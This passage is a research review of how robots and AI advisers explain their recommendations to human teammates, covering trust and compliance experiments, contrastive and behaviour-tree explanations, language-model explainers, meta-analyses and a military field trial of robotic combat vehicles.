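Wang and colleagues' 2018 experiment avoided the problem of separate rounds by having the same people work both with and without explanations. The researchers analysed data from 61 cadets at a US military academy. Each cadet carried out eight missions, each with a different robot, and every robot made three wrong calls across 15 buildings. Half of the robots stated their confidence. The researchers also varied whether a robot looked like a dog or a machine, and whether it admitted its errors and promised to learn from them.

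The confidence figure raised correct decisions from 69% to 85%, while compliance fell from 89% to 79%. In 2016, people who received a confidence figure followed the robot somewhat more often than those who received no explanation. The two results are consistent when right and wrong calls are counted separately. By the same calculation as before, cadets without the figure followed nearly every wrong call and 86% of the right ones. With the figure, they followed about a third of the wrong calls and 90% of the right ones.

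Wang and colleagues also point out that compliance of 79% is close to the robot's reliability of 80%, and take this as a sign of calibrated trust. The match alone is not enough to show that, because someone who followed 80% of the robot's calls at random would decide correctly only 68% of the time. The rise in correct decisions is stronger evidence.

The experiment also tested whether cadets understood the robot as well as they thought. With the confidence figure, their average rating of their own understanding rose from 2.75 to 3.65 out of 7, but their average score for identifying which of the robot's components needed repair fell from 0.41 to 0.28 out of 1. Wang and colleagues suggest that cadets with a figure didn't think about where it came from, while those without one tried to work out what was wrong. A confidence figure may therefore be enough for a teammate deciding whether to wear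 gear, but an engineer fixing the robot needs to know about the camera. The experiment did not include sensor readings, which might have helped with both tasks.

Admitting errors had no significant effect on any measure. It may have raised trust slightly, from 2.86 to 3.13, when the robot gave no confidence figure (p = 0.054 for the interaction). Each cadet got a new robot in the next mission, so they never saw whether a robot learned as it had promised.

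After the first mission, cadets trusted the robots that looked like dogs less than the ones that looked like machines (3.58 compared with 4.39), but the difference was no longer significant from the second mission on. The effect of the confidence figure lasted throughout the missions.

### How individual cadets used the confidence figure

Pynadath, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Clustering Behavior to Recognize Subjective Beliefs in Human-Agent Teams*, examined each cadet's sequence of decisions. They published the robot's confidence at every building in the second mission:

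| Robot's verdict | Buildings | Confidence | What was inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 11 | 96% or 97% | No threat |
| Safe | 3 | 63% | Gunmen |
| Dangerous | 1 | 86% | Chemicals |

A cadet who ignored the robot whenever its confidence was below 80% would have made every decision correctly. Cadets achieved this in more than 100 missions with the confidence figure and in none without it, although nine came close through luck.

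A real robot's confidence is unlikely to separate its right calls from its wrong ones so neatly. If a robot's probabilities are accurate, calls made with 63% confidence are right about 63% of the time, but in this mission they were all wrong. The experiment therefore shows how people use a number that separates right calls from wrong ones perfectly. A number that separated them less well would probably help people less.

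The robot could also have avoided these errors by using its own belief better. When it was 63% confident that a building was safe, it put the chance of danger at 37%. An injury added 180 seconds to the mission, so by the robot's own estimate the team would lose an average of 67 seconds by going in without gear. Wearing the gear added only 40. A robot whose reward function matched the mission's time penalties would have advised gear at all three buildings and been right about all 15. The confidence figure helped cadets partly because it let them correct a recommendation that did not follow from the robot's belief and those penalties.

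Even with such a clear signal, many cadets did not find the right threshold. Eleven made every decision correctly in all four missions with the confidence figure, but another 14 made at least one wrong decision in every mission. Three of those 14 never wore the gear. Pynadath and colleagues attribute this to motivation, since these cadets may have minded the game's penalty for dying less than the wait to put the gear on.

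A common mistake was to follow the robot only when its confidence was at least 90%. Cadets who did this avoided the gunmen, but they also ignored a warning given with 86% confidence and entered a building full of chemicals without gear. The wording may have contributed, because wearing gear makes sense both when the robot has low confidence in a "safe" verdict and when it has slightly low confidence in a "dangerous" one.

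Stating the probability of danger would avoid this problem, because a higher number would always mean more reason to wear the gear. In the second mission, the figures would have been 3% or 4% for the safe buildings, 37% for those with gunmen and 86% for the one with chemicals. Wang and colleagues included a template in 2015 that gave the probability that dangerous chemicals were present, before changing the wording to confidence. They have not compared the two versions.

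### Predicting who will follow the robot

Since cadets responded so differently to the same message, a robot might do better by adapting its explanations to each person. It would first need a way to tell people apart. In *Comparing Psychometric and Behavioral Predictors of Compliance During Human-AI Interactions*, Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023) compared two sources of information: a 12-item questionnaire on general trust in other people, developed for online shopping, and what people did early in the task.

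The analysis used data from the 2016 and 2018 experiments and from a 2022 experiment in which a learning robot based its explanations on decision trees. The questionnaire did not predict compliance in the first two experiments. In the third, people who scored one point higher followed about 5% fewer recommendations, the opposite of what the questionnaire's designers would expect. Early behaviour was a better predictor. In all three experiments, people who followed the robot's first recommendation followed more of the later ones, by about 9 percentage points in the 2016 data, 4 in the 2018 data and 12 in the 2022 data.

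Gurney and colleagues suggest that a robot could give a fuller explanation to someone who is unlikely to comply. This would help someone who was ignoring good advice. But the cadets who did best ignored the robot three times per mission, and a robot that treated each refusal as a lack of trust might talk them out of their best decisions.

In the 2016 data, a person's first choice also added little to the experimental condition as a predictor of later compliance. The version of the robot people worked with, including its reliability and the kind of explanation it gave, accounted for 42% of the variation in their later compliance. Adding their first choice raised this to 45%.

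## Later methods for producing explanations, from contrast to language models

The scout robot's confidence figure helped people decide when to doubt it, but didn't show what they stood to gain or lose by choosing differently. Some earlier programs reported such consequences, but for simpler models called Markov decision processes (MDPs). In an MDP, unlike a POMDP, the machine can always observe the current state of the world, though it may still be unable to predict the results of its actions. Elizalde and colleagues identified the variable that mattered most to each recommendation, to help train power plant operators. Khan and Poupart used templates to report how often a recommended action would lead to valuable outcomes, and Dodson and colleagues generated arguments for the courses that a program recommended to students.

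Wang and colleagues considered the existing methods insufficient for a robot's quantitative reasoning. The teammate most needs to hear about the scout's doubt in its camera, but an MDP version of the scout would have none to report, because it would always know whether gunmen were inside a building.

### Comparing the robot's choice with an alternative

People who ask why a robot did something often have another action in mind, and a contrastive explanation compares the two. In *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations*, Chen, Boggess and Feng (2020) generated such explanations for robots that plan with Markov decision processes. In their online study of 100 people, the explanations improved understanding and trust and reduced mental effort.

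*Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) deals with conflicting goals. Its robot delivers packages inside a building and tries to arrive quickly, avoid collisions and keep out of private areas. The robot knows the map and its own position, but not whether it will hit an obstacle on the way. Each goal *i* has a weight *kᵢ*, and the robot chooses the plan with the lowest weighted total cost. It then builds an explanation in three steps.

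1. It works out what its plan π means for each goal separately. Starting from state *s*, the expected amount of time, collisions or intrusion is

   *Jᵢ*(*s*) = *QAᵢ*(*s*, π(*s*)) + Σₛ′ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, π(*s*)) *Jᵢ*(*s*′),

   which adds the amount from the next action to the expected amount from all later ones.
2. For each goal, it looks for a plan that does noticeably better on that goal. To find one, it solves the planning problem again with a limit on that goal, such as a maximum travel time, and keeps the other goals' costs as low as it can.
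3. It puts the differences into a template.

Sukkerd and colleagues mention an alternative route that is 5 minutes faster but adds 0.4 expected collisions. Suppose the robot's own route takes 10 minutes, with 0.2 expected collisions, and the routes are equally intrusive. The robot would report both differences and say that the time saved is not worth the extra risk.

If a collision counts as 20 lost minutes, the robot's route totals 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 14 minutes and the faster route 5 + 0.6 × 20 = 17. If it counts as 10 minutes, the totals are 12 and 11, so the faster route is better. The two routes tie when a collision counts as 5 / 0.4 = 12.5 minutes. Someone who counts a collision as 15 minutes would still choose the robot's route, but someone who counts it as 5 can tell, without knowing the robot's weights, that the robot gives collisions more weight than they do. The scout's reward templates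 did not allow this check.

For this method, people still have to specify which features of the building affect each goal, how to measure each goal and what to call it. They also write the templates and decide how large an improvement makes an alternative worth mentioning. If they set this threshold too low, the robot may compare its plan with one that is almost identical.

To test the method, Sukkerd and colleagues gave each participant a set of preferences, such as a dollar cost per second of travel, and asked whether the robot's plan was the best one under those preferences. Everyone saw the plan's travel time, expected collisions and intrusiveness, but only half saw the comparison with alternatives. The analysis covered 99 people.

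The comparison multiplied the odds of a correct judgement by 3.8. For a typical participant and question, the published regression implies that the chance of a correct judgement rose from 68% to 89% when the robot's priorities matched the participant's, and from 44% to 75% when they differed. Without the comparison, participants were wrong more often than right when the priorities differed, yet just as confident as when they matched. Knowing what a plan will achieve is of limited use to someone who doesn't know the alternatives. But participants only judged plans and did no task with the robot.

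The scout could give the same kind of explanation if it averaged the consequences over its belief. In the earlier example with suspicious talk and a ten-minute injury penalty, it could report that going in without gear would save one minute but lose about five on average.

Kraske and colleagues use a method of this kind for POMDPs, comparing a robot's plan with a path that the user draws. In their second simulated case, a user asks why the robot did not visit the most valuable place of interest. The robot does not have enough battery to get there on either plan. On the same measure as before, the robot's plan scores 0.550 for finding the hidden target, and the user's path scores 0.241.

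This comparison may favor the robot, because its plan responds to new sensor readings and the user's path doesn't. A person who drew that path would probably leave it after learning that the target was nearby. Kraske and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They also leave translating the numbers into plain language to future work, so somebody would still have to write or generate the sentences.

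### Choosing when to explain

Robots that replan as they learn more can confuse their teammates. In *Augmented Reality-Based Explainable AI Strategies for Establishing Appropriate Reliance and Trust* (Luebbers, Tabrez and Hayes, 2022), people played a game in which they searched for mines with a simulated drone. An augmented-reality headset showed recommended moves as arrows, the probability of a mine in each place as a coloured map, or both. People who saw both trusted the guidance more than people who saw either alone, and departed from the arrows more often than people who saw only arrows. They often found sudden changes of route confusing and wanted an explanation.

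Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Justification for Enabling Explainable Decision Support in Human-Robot Teaming*, turned this into a rule for when to explain. The robot estimates two mismatches. *D* is the difference between the reward it expects from its recommendation and the reward the person expects from their own plan. *T* is the difference between the two routes, with more weight on places near the person. The value of explaining is the largest of

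α*D*, β*T* and γ*D* + κ*T*,

where designers choose the four weights. The robot explains if this value exceeds the cost of interrupting. It can't observe what the person expects, so it assumes that they still believe its last message. It would misjudge someone who had rejected that message or discovered something themselves.

Ten graduate students in robotics and related fields watched recordings of a treasure hunt and rated how useful an explanation would be at various moments. Moments chosen by the rule scored 4.16 out of 5, compared with 2.74 for every fourth turn and 2.34 for every turn. Explaining every fourth turn produced as many explanations as the rule did, five in 21 turns, so the rule's advantage over that schedule came from its timing.

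In a second experiment, 91 people played the treasure hunt, helped by drones with unreliable sensors. For everyone who received explanations, the rule determined the timing, so the experiment tested the explanations' content.

| Explanation for a new route | Treasures found | Moves that followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3 | 71% |
| Map of treasure probabilities | 7.0 | 71% |
| Probabilities at the old and new destinations | 7.8 | 75% |
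| Expected moves to the next treasure on each route | 8.5 | 82% |
| Expected total treasures on each route | 9.3 | 85% |

Both messages about expected results led to significantly more treasures than no explanation, but the messages about probabilities did not. This is some of the clearest evidence that a contrastive explanation can improve a team's results when the state of the world is hidden. A message that states the consequences of a belief may help more than one that states the belief itself.

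However, the drones gave good advice, and the more people followed it, the more treasure they found (a correlation of 0.77), so we can't tell from the experiment whether the same messages would help people reject bad advice. The most successful message also relied on a rough estimate of the total number of treasures, which the drones calculated with a heuristic that combined the odds on the current route with the remaining uncertainty about the whole maze.

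*Autonomous Policy Explanations for Effective Human-Machine Teaming* (Tabrez, 2024) recommends messages about results when the robot is highly competent or the person is less skilled, and messages about probabilities when the robot is less competent or the person is highly skilled. The advice is sensible, but the treasure hunt did not vary the drones' competence.

Tabrez also describes an earlier game of colour sudoku in which a robot arm inferred which part of the task its partner had misunderstood and explained the mistake the person was about to make. Irreversible mistakes fell to 20%, compared with 80% without such explanations. This is a large gain, but the robot could work out the correct move, which the scout often cannot.

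Some robots also estimate a teammate's user type or level of trust. In *Not all users are the same* (2021), a robot uses a POMDP whose hidden state includes the type of user. It may withhold an explanation to learn the person's type from whether they are puzzled. In *Trust-Aware Planning* (2021), a robot weighs how well a plan fits people's expectations against the effort of carrying it out and explaining it, and can choose differently depending on how much the person trusts it. Such a robot might explain less to people who already trust it, though those whose trust is undeserved may need an explanation most.

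In *Design of Human-Aware Robotic Decision Support Systems*, Natarajan, Xue and colleagues (2023) propose that their trust-estimating robot also judge a person's ability. It would offer help when the expected progress outweighs the effort of evaluating that help. In a pilot, 36 people played the code-breaking game Mastermind with suggestions from a robot. Explanations of which factors mattered most reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance among strong players, but only under-reliance among weak ones. Weak players may not have known enough to recognise a bad suggestion even when given the reasons for it. The pilot supplied data for training the adaptive robot, which the researchers planned to test in a second study.

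### Reasons taken from decision trees and behaviour trees

A robot that has learned its behaviour may have no readable list of goals and probabilities. One remedy is a decision tree, a series of questions whose answers lead to an action and serve as its explanation. For the scout, the first question might be whether the camera detected a gunman, and the next whether the microphone picked up suspicious talk. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Human-Robot Teams* (Pynadath, Gurney and Wang, 2022) studied how decision-tree explanations affect transparency. A path through the tree shows which readings determined the decision, but not how close it was. The robot could follow the same path to recommend protective gear whether the danger was 11% or 90%.

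Behaviour trees are different because the robot uses them to control what it does. Their branches contain actions, such as picking up a screw, and conditions, such as whether a screw is visible. A sequence node runs its branches in order until one fails, while a fallback node tries them until one succeeds. If the robot stops, software can find and name the failed branch.

In *Reactive or Proactive?*, LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024) built two kinds of explanation this way. The first named the failed task and the action that caused the failure, as in "I could not pick screw because I was not able to detect screw". The second used extra nodes to check the robot's assumptions, such as whether the bin had moved, so the robot could explain a failure before it happened. The researchers inserted these nodes by hand and wrote a description for each.

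They showed videos of the robot to 186 people. When the screw bin was empty, 24% of viewers identified the cause if the robot gave no reason, 38% if it named the failed action and 63% if it reported the violated assumption. When the caddy for the screws was out of reach, the figures were 33%, 39% and 81%. Trust also rose with each step, from 3.66 to 4.08 to 4.47 out of 7. The best explanations came earlier and contained more information, so the experiment doesn't show how much the timing mattered. As in the Minecraft follow-up, the right answer was often just what the robot had reported. But a correct diagnosis would help a co-worker choose between refilling the bin and moving the caddy closer.

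*Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2025) describes software that answers questions of the form "why A and not B?" The software turns a robot's behaviour tree into a model of causes and effects, then searches for changes that would have led to B. Suppose a robot running memory exercises ends a session, and a caregiver asks why it did not repeat the sequence. The software might find that the user's frustration was 0.8, and that the robot would have repeated the sequence at 0.7 or lower. This is more useful than reporting only that the user was frustrated, because it also gives the caregiver the threshold.

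Love and colleagues tested whether these explanations were faithful by running the same simulated robot twice and changing one fact in the second run. When the robot's behaviour changed, they asked the software why. The explanations included the altered fact in all 687 such cases with randomly generated trees and in all 196 with the memory exercise.

This is strong evidence that the search does not miss causes, but the test does not penalise long lists. When the simulated user had no memory, the software produced about 19 explanations on average and up to 37. A person would still need help finding the one that mattered. The result also depends on what designers enter, including which facts each action uses or changes. If they leave out a link between two facts, the search may miss the explanation that depends on it.

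### Text written by people and text from a learned model

*Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (Das, Banerjee and Chernova, 2021) compared hand-written explanations with generated ones, a comparison missing from the scout experiments. The study used a simulated robot that moved household objects and sometimes got stuck.

Das and colleagues first tested hand-written explanations on 70 people to see which helped most. Including the surrounding circumstances significantly improved people's ability to identify the cause of a failure. For example, "Robot could not find the object" helped less than a version adding that the object was hidden from view. The researchers then trained a neural network on 60 kitchen simulations, in which they had labelled each failure with the most helpful type of explanation. Given data on the robot and its surroundings, the network generated an explanation word by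 word.

In an unfamiliar office, the ten trained versions of the network matched the correct sentence 82% of the time on average. Some errors would have misled a helper. For example, the network sometimes reported that an object was too far away when the fault was in the robot's navigation. A helper who believed this would move the object, and the robot still wouldn't work.

A second study gave 41 people no explanation, a hand-written one or one generated by the network. Both types of explanation made people significantly better at identifying the cause than no explanation did, and the two types did not differ significantly (p = 0.97). Hand-written explanations also made people significantly better at choosing the right remedy (p = 0.038), but the improvement from generated ones was just short of significant (p = 0.060).

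Das and colleagues conclude that the generated explanations were just as effective. The evidence doesn't fully support this, because with groups of 12 to 15 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. They also used whichever of their ten networks was most accurate on the same office simulations that participants later saw. It might make more errors in another building.

The network also relied on sentences that people had written for all six causes of failure, and it learned when to use each one. This solves the problem of choosing a message for the situation, but a seventh cause would require new text and new training examples.

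### Language models as explainers

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can write explanations that nobody prepared in advance and answer questions however a teammate phrases them, but they still need information about the robot. Love and colleagues describe systems that give the model a robot's current beliefs and intentions, its rules and activity logs along with a profile of the user, or its whole behaviour tree along with a list of violated assumptions.

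*Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* has a language model rewrite the full narratives mentioned earlier, which gives it less freedom to invent reasons. A shorter version can still leave out a doubt that mattered. The researchers have tested how well the text adapts to users' requests, but have not yet run experiments on trust and collaboration.

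*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* shows how much the information given to the language model matters. The researchers had no access to the reasoning of the agent they were explaining, so they trained a decision tree to imitate its behaviour. For each action, software traces the path through the tree and turns it into text. The language model receives this text with a description of the task and some worked examples. People write the description and examples once for each setting.

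The agents searched a simulated building for victims. A "rescue" agent cleared rubble as soon as it found any, while a "search" agent explored every room first. The most revealing cases were ambiguous because both agents would have made the same move for different reasons. An expert checked 20 GPT-4 explanations for each combination in the table.

| Information given to the model | Rescue agent's strategy correct | Search agent's strategy correct |
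|---|---|---|
| Path through the decision tree | 90% | 90% |
| Samples of the agent's states and actions | 60% | 0% |
| Neither | 70% | 0% |

Without the decision tree, GPT-4's explanations relied on the assumption that an agent in a rescue task would rescue people as soon as it could. This assumption sounded sensible and was right for one agent but wrong every time for the other. Even with the tree, GPT-4 identified the search agent's specific goal in only 35% of the ambiguous cases.

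GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may make better use of samples of behaviour. But a better model still cannot recover a reason that its input does not contain. If both strategies fit all of that input, the model can accurately report only that either is possible. In the scout's case, a model could not determine from the sensor readings and the advice alone how heavily the designers had weighted injury.

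The researchers also asked 29 people to predict the agent's next move before and after reading an explanation. With explanations based on the decision tree, the odds of a correct prediction were about 4 times as high as with no explanation, about 14 times as high as with explanations based on samples of behaviour, and 18 times as high as with a template that listed the tree's rules. If these estimates are comparable, both alternatives were worse than no explanation. People predicted about as well with the tree-based text as with text by a human expert, but they preferred the expert's.

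This seems to conflict with a user study cited by Love and colleagues, which found a language model's explanations of a robot less understandable and less trustworthy than templated ones. The templates may account for much of the difference. A list of rules from a decision tree is hard to read, while a template such as LeMasurier's is a short sentence designed for a co-worker. A language model's advantage depends on how good the prepared text would have been.

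The prediction study also found no significant relation between the errors in the explanations and the errors participants reported. The researchers conclude that people cannot reliably detect made-up details, but the result is too imprecise to settle this, since it is compatible with people being anywhere from much worse to much better than chance. However, some participants in follow-up interviews knowingly accepted explanations that did not fit the agent's strategy, because the explanations could have been true of another agent. A robot's designers therefore shouldn't count on teammates to catch false reasons.

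### How to tell whether a reason is faithful

The search and rescue agents followed simple rules that the researchers had written, so the expert could compare each explanation with the real reason. Most learned robots have no written rules to check an explanation against. The decision tree does not fully solve this problem, because it imitates the agent's actions but may use different rules to choose them. An explanation can therefore be wrong because the tree misrepresents the agent or because the language model misrepresents the tree.

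Another test is whether an explanation helps people predict behaviour. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), people guess how a language model will answer a follow-up question, then see an explanation and guess again. They must predict the model's answer even if they think it is wrong. This distinguishes understanding the model from knowing the subject, which matters when a person has to anticipate a machine teammate's mistake.

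But a false reason can still lead to correct predictions. The scout could explain that it advises gear after suspicious talk because anyone who talks that way is armed. With the figures used earlier, a teammate who believed this would predict the scout's advice correctly but be overconfident that gunmen were inside, since the real chance is about even. *Model-Agnostic* argues that an explanation only has to be faithful enough for its purpose, as when we predict what a pet will do without knowing its exact reasoning. That is reasonable for anticipating routine behaviour, but less so for deciding whether to overrule a robot in an unusual case.

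Love and colleagues test causes more directly by changing one fact and checking the result. They used this method to compare their software with a language model that had to explain the behaviour tree on its own, and found their software more accurate and faster. Developers could combine the two approaches by having software find the cause and a language model put it into words. They would still need to check that the wording preserved the cause and any numbers.

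### Wider coverage and the cost of a false reason

Tabrez notes that current methods require a lot of hand engineering for each setting and work poorly when the environment changes. He hopes that large general-purpose models will help, but warns that their invented statements could be catastrophic where safety is at stake.

Whether a language model's wider coverage is worth the risk of wrong answers depends on how much harm those answers do. In a made-up example, a teammate asks 100 questions. Templates answer 60 correctly and leave the rest unanswered, while a language model answers all 100 but gets 10 wrong. The model adds 30 correct answers and 10 wrong ones, so it is better than the templates only if a wrong answer does less than three times as much harm as a correct one does good.

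Using the model only for the 40 questions without a template could be better. If it gets a tenth of those wrong, it adds 36 correct answers and 4 wrong ones. But questions nobody foresaw are probably harder, and if all 10 errors fall among those 40, restricting the model to them brings no benefit.

The harm is likely to be greatest for people who cannot check what they hear. *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026) describes a robot guide dog for blind and visually impaired people that generates messages such as "Chair on left, moving right" as it walks. The researchers varied how much information the language model received about the scene and the planned movement, then measured satisfaction and trust. Users particularly valued informative and complete explanations. If the chair were actually on the right, a blind user, unlike a sighted teammate,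 might find out only by walking into it.

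## Pooled reviews and observation of teams outside the laboratory

Many experiments on explanations have only 15 to 30 people per group, so a single experiment can easily miss a modest effect or overstate it. A meta-analysis reduces this problem by averaging the results of many experiments. To put errors, trust ratings and other outcomes on one scale, researchers divide the difference between two groups' averages by the typical spread of scores within a group. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.5 means that the average person in one group scores higher than about 69% of the other group.

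### What more transparency does on average

Sargent, Walters and Wickens published a meta-analysis of automation transparency in 2023. They counted several things as transparency, including explanations of how a system works, the system's confidence in its own prediction and the raw data behind it. Short (2026), in *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, lists the average effects of adding transparency or increasing it:

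| Outcome | Overall | Routine work | When the automation fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.81 | 0.72 | 1.12 |
| Dependence (how often people use the automation) | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.92 |
| Error rate | −0.99 | −1.02 | −0.44 |

Transparency raised trust almost twice as much as it raised dependence. In a 2024 meta-analysis, Patton and Wickens found a similar ratio when machines became more reliable. Someone who measured only trust would therefore overestimate the change in behaviour.

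The drop in errors is large, and more encouraging than the results of most of the robot experiments. But it is less than half as large when the automation fails, which is when a teammate most needs help. There also seems to be little evidence about errors during failures. If the overall figure is roughly a weighted average of the figures for routine work and for failures, routine work accounts for about 95% of the weight.

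Transparency increased dependence most when the automation failed, yet people made fewer errors. This is strange because following more wrong outputs would have led to more errors. The figures for dependence and errors may come from different experiments, or people may have kept using the automation while correcting its mistakes.

Another meta-analysis, Rajabiyazdi's *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, combined ten studies and did not establish that transparency improves task performance on average. Transparency may still have an effect, since an average of ten dissimilar studies can be very imprecise. But this result means that the large drop in errors may depend on which studies the researchers included.

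### Who can act on the information

Some of the disagreement may come from what people could do with the information. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 papers reporting controlled experiments and grouped them by the person's role instead of calculating an average effect. In six papers people responded to a machine's proposals, in five they supervised the machine and could take over, and in six they only watched.

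Transparency looked most useful to people who had to accept or reject proposals. In one study, participants with more information accepted more correct proposals and rejected more wrong ones. The soldier-detection explanation did not produce this selective reliance. Decisions were also more accurate in two other studies. The performance of people who only monitored a machine improved little. Three of the monitoring papers used the Army's squad robot, so they partly repeat evidence already described.

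The review also covers three experiments by Skraaning and Jamieson with licensed nuclear control room operators. Operators rated their situation awareness higher when spoken messages told them what equipment had failed and why, but not when the messages told them only what had failed. But van de Merwe and colleagues warn that the questionnaire may measure people's confidence in their awareness more than awareness itself. In another experiment, an automated agent ran the whole plant and separate displays showed its activities. Operators with these displays detected fewer process deviations and checked system information less often. The extra information may have drawn their attention from the plant to the agent.

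Most of the 17 papers found that transparency either left mental workload unchanged or reduced it. Only two found an increase, and in one of them people apparently found the extra text tiring to read. This supports having robots explain themselves, but a robot's teammate may be busier than the participants were.

### Whether unreliable machines benefit more

An explanation has more chances to help when a machine errs often, because people have more mistakes to catch. Short cites four earlier experiments that varied both reliability and transparency, with conflicting results. Two of them, including the one by Wright and colleagues with the squad robot, found no interaction between reliability and transparency.

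In a 2024 experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, people chose how to use unmanned vehicles with help from an automated adviser that was right 65% or 90% of the time. More transparency improved their accuracy and reduced disuse only with the less reliable adviser. It also partly prevented the loss of trust when reliability was low. In a 2017 experiment by Kaltenbach and Dolgov, transparency instead made trust depend more on reliability. The second result may be preferable, since trust should fall when a machine becomes less reliable.

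Short ran two experiments on this question, with 208 and 163 participants. Participants used snow forecasts that were 70% or 90% reliable to decide whether to close a school, which was the right choice if at least 6 inches fell. Some also saw the raw data. Higher reliability increased trust, dependence and accuracy. Seeing the raw data seemed to help more when the forecasts were 70% reliable, but this was only a trend.

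The forecasts in the two experiments were also wrong for different reasons. In one, the weather was hard to predict, and the raw data agreed with the forecast even when the forecast was wrong, so the data could not reveal the error. In the other, the algorithm had miscalculated, so a mismatch between the data and the forecast could reveal it. The scout robot's two-sensor explanations had the same weakness as the raw data in the experiment with hard-to-predict weather.

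### Explanations from AI advisers

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (0.64), but worse than the better of the two working alone (−0.23). The researchers also compared the effects by whether the AI gave an explanation and whether it stated its confidence.

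| | Explanation | No explanation | Confidence stated | Not stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of effects | 142 | 228 | 101 | 269 |
| Compared with the person alone | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Compared with the better of person and AI | −0.25 | −0.21 | −0.12 | −0.29 |

Neither feature made a significant difference, and the researchers suggest that the field give both less attention. For explanations, the averages are almost identical.

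The cadets in the scout mission gained much more from a confidence figure, but their figure perfectly separated right calls from wrong ones, so their gain is probably close to the most such a figure could provide.

The average can also be near zero because explanations help in some experiments and hurt in others. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that the effect of explanations depends on the type of AI, but they had too few studies to test this. They did find that people and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI (0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54).

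One of the experiments they describe illustrates this. People received an AI system's prediction, and in some cases a description of how accurate the system was on that type of item. These are the shares of correct answers:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. If so, explanations may help most when teammates know enough to check them, as the Mastermind pilot also suggested. The baseline may also explain part of the pattern, because a person who is better than the AI can match the baseline by ignoring it, while a person who is worse has to follow the AI almost always.

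### A newer analysis that favours explanations

In October 2026, the same researchers published *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a much larger analysis of generative AI systems such as chatbots. AI agents find the studies, extract the numbers and update the results as new papers appear. It covers 1,955 effects from 420 papers, almost none of them in the 2024 analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (0.53). Where researchers had also tested the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than the better of people alone and the AI alone (−0.35).

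This time, explanations were associated with a larger improvement over people working alone (p = 0.002). The change from 2024 may reflect better explanations, since a language model can tailor them to the question. But the experiments differ in many other ways, and the researchers tested many features without correcting for multiple tests. They treat the result as an idea for future experiments, not as evidence that explanations caused the improvement.

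Indiscriminate reliance could produce the same result. As the arithmetic at the start showed, an explanation that persuades people to follow a better machine more often raises their share of correct decisions, even if it doesn't help them recognise any errors. *AutoAnalysis* also found larger improvements over people alone when the AI outperformed them, so indiscriminate reliance could account for some of the association.

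A more demanding test is whether people with explanations outperform the AI alone. When the AI is the stronger partner, people cannot do this by relying on it indiscriminately. Only 171 of the 1,955 effects come from experiments that measured the AI alone, and the researchers report no significant benefit of explanations in that comparison.

The automated method adds some uncertainty. A second AI agent from another developer checked 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the decisions about abstracts and 83% of those about full papers, and found no wrong numbers in the extracted results. The researchers' own checks were equally small. Smaller experiments also reported larger improvements over people alone, which can happen when unsuccessful small studies go unpublished.

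### How far the averages apply to a robot with prepared text

The two analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues record whether an explanation was present, but not whether people wrote it in advance. The 2024 analysis includes 65 effects, about 18% of the total, from Wizard of Oz experiments. Some of those experiments may have used prepared explanations, but the analysis does not count how many did. *AutoAnalysis* excludes Wizard of Oz experiments and simple rule-based aids, so it provides almost no evidence about scripted robots.

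Machines that made many errors are better represented. In the 2024 analysis, the person alone outperformed the AI in 121 of the 370 effects, about a third. Explanations might work differently with these weaker machines, but the published averages for explanations combine their results with those of stronger ones.

Van de Merwe and colleagues classed only one of the 17 papers they reviewed as robotics, although several of the nine military ones involved simulated robots or unmanned vehicles. Twelve of the 17 tested people without expertise in the task, mostly students or local residents. Every paper compared more transparency with less, but the added information ranged from battery indicators to predicted outcomes, so an average across the papers can't isolate the effect of a written reason.

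*From testbeds to high-stakes work* (2026), a review of research on human-AI teams, warns against treating robot teams as a simple extension of other work with AI. Robots and their teammates have to coordinate despite uncertainty and limited communication, and they may need to pass control back and forth. The scout's teammate may lose the radio link halfway through an explanation, whereas a person choosing between two loan applications can reread one. The averages are therefore a reason to expect little from explanations that don't help with a decision, but they can't reliably predict how large the effect will be in any particular robot team.

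### A live-fire exercise at Fort Carson

Soldiers tested weaponised robotic vehicles at Fort Carson, Colorado, in 2020, controlling them from inside modified armoured vehicles. Twelve soldiers from one platoon took part, eight of them as operators and gunners for the robots. They had trained in simulation and then on the vehicles. Brewer, Baker and colleagues collected gunnery scores, questionnaires, recordings and the soldiers' comments for *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (2022).

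Four robot crews each completed seven scored engagements, in which they had to find and destroy targets. They reached the qualifying score of 70 in 23 of the 28 engagements. The least experienced crew had four of the five failures because it was slow to identify targets and to fire.

Despite these scores, the robot crews rated their equipment poorly:

| Average rating | Operators | Gunners |
|---|---|---|
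| Trust in cameras and similar systems (0 to 100) | 25.9 | 50.6 |
| The robotic vehicle is safe (1 to 7) | 1.86 | 3.67 |
| The robotic vehicle is trustworthy (1 to 7) | 1.57 | 3.50 |
| The robotic vehicle's autonomous capability (1 to 7) | 1.43 | 2.00 |

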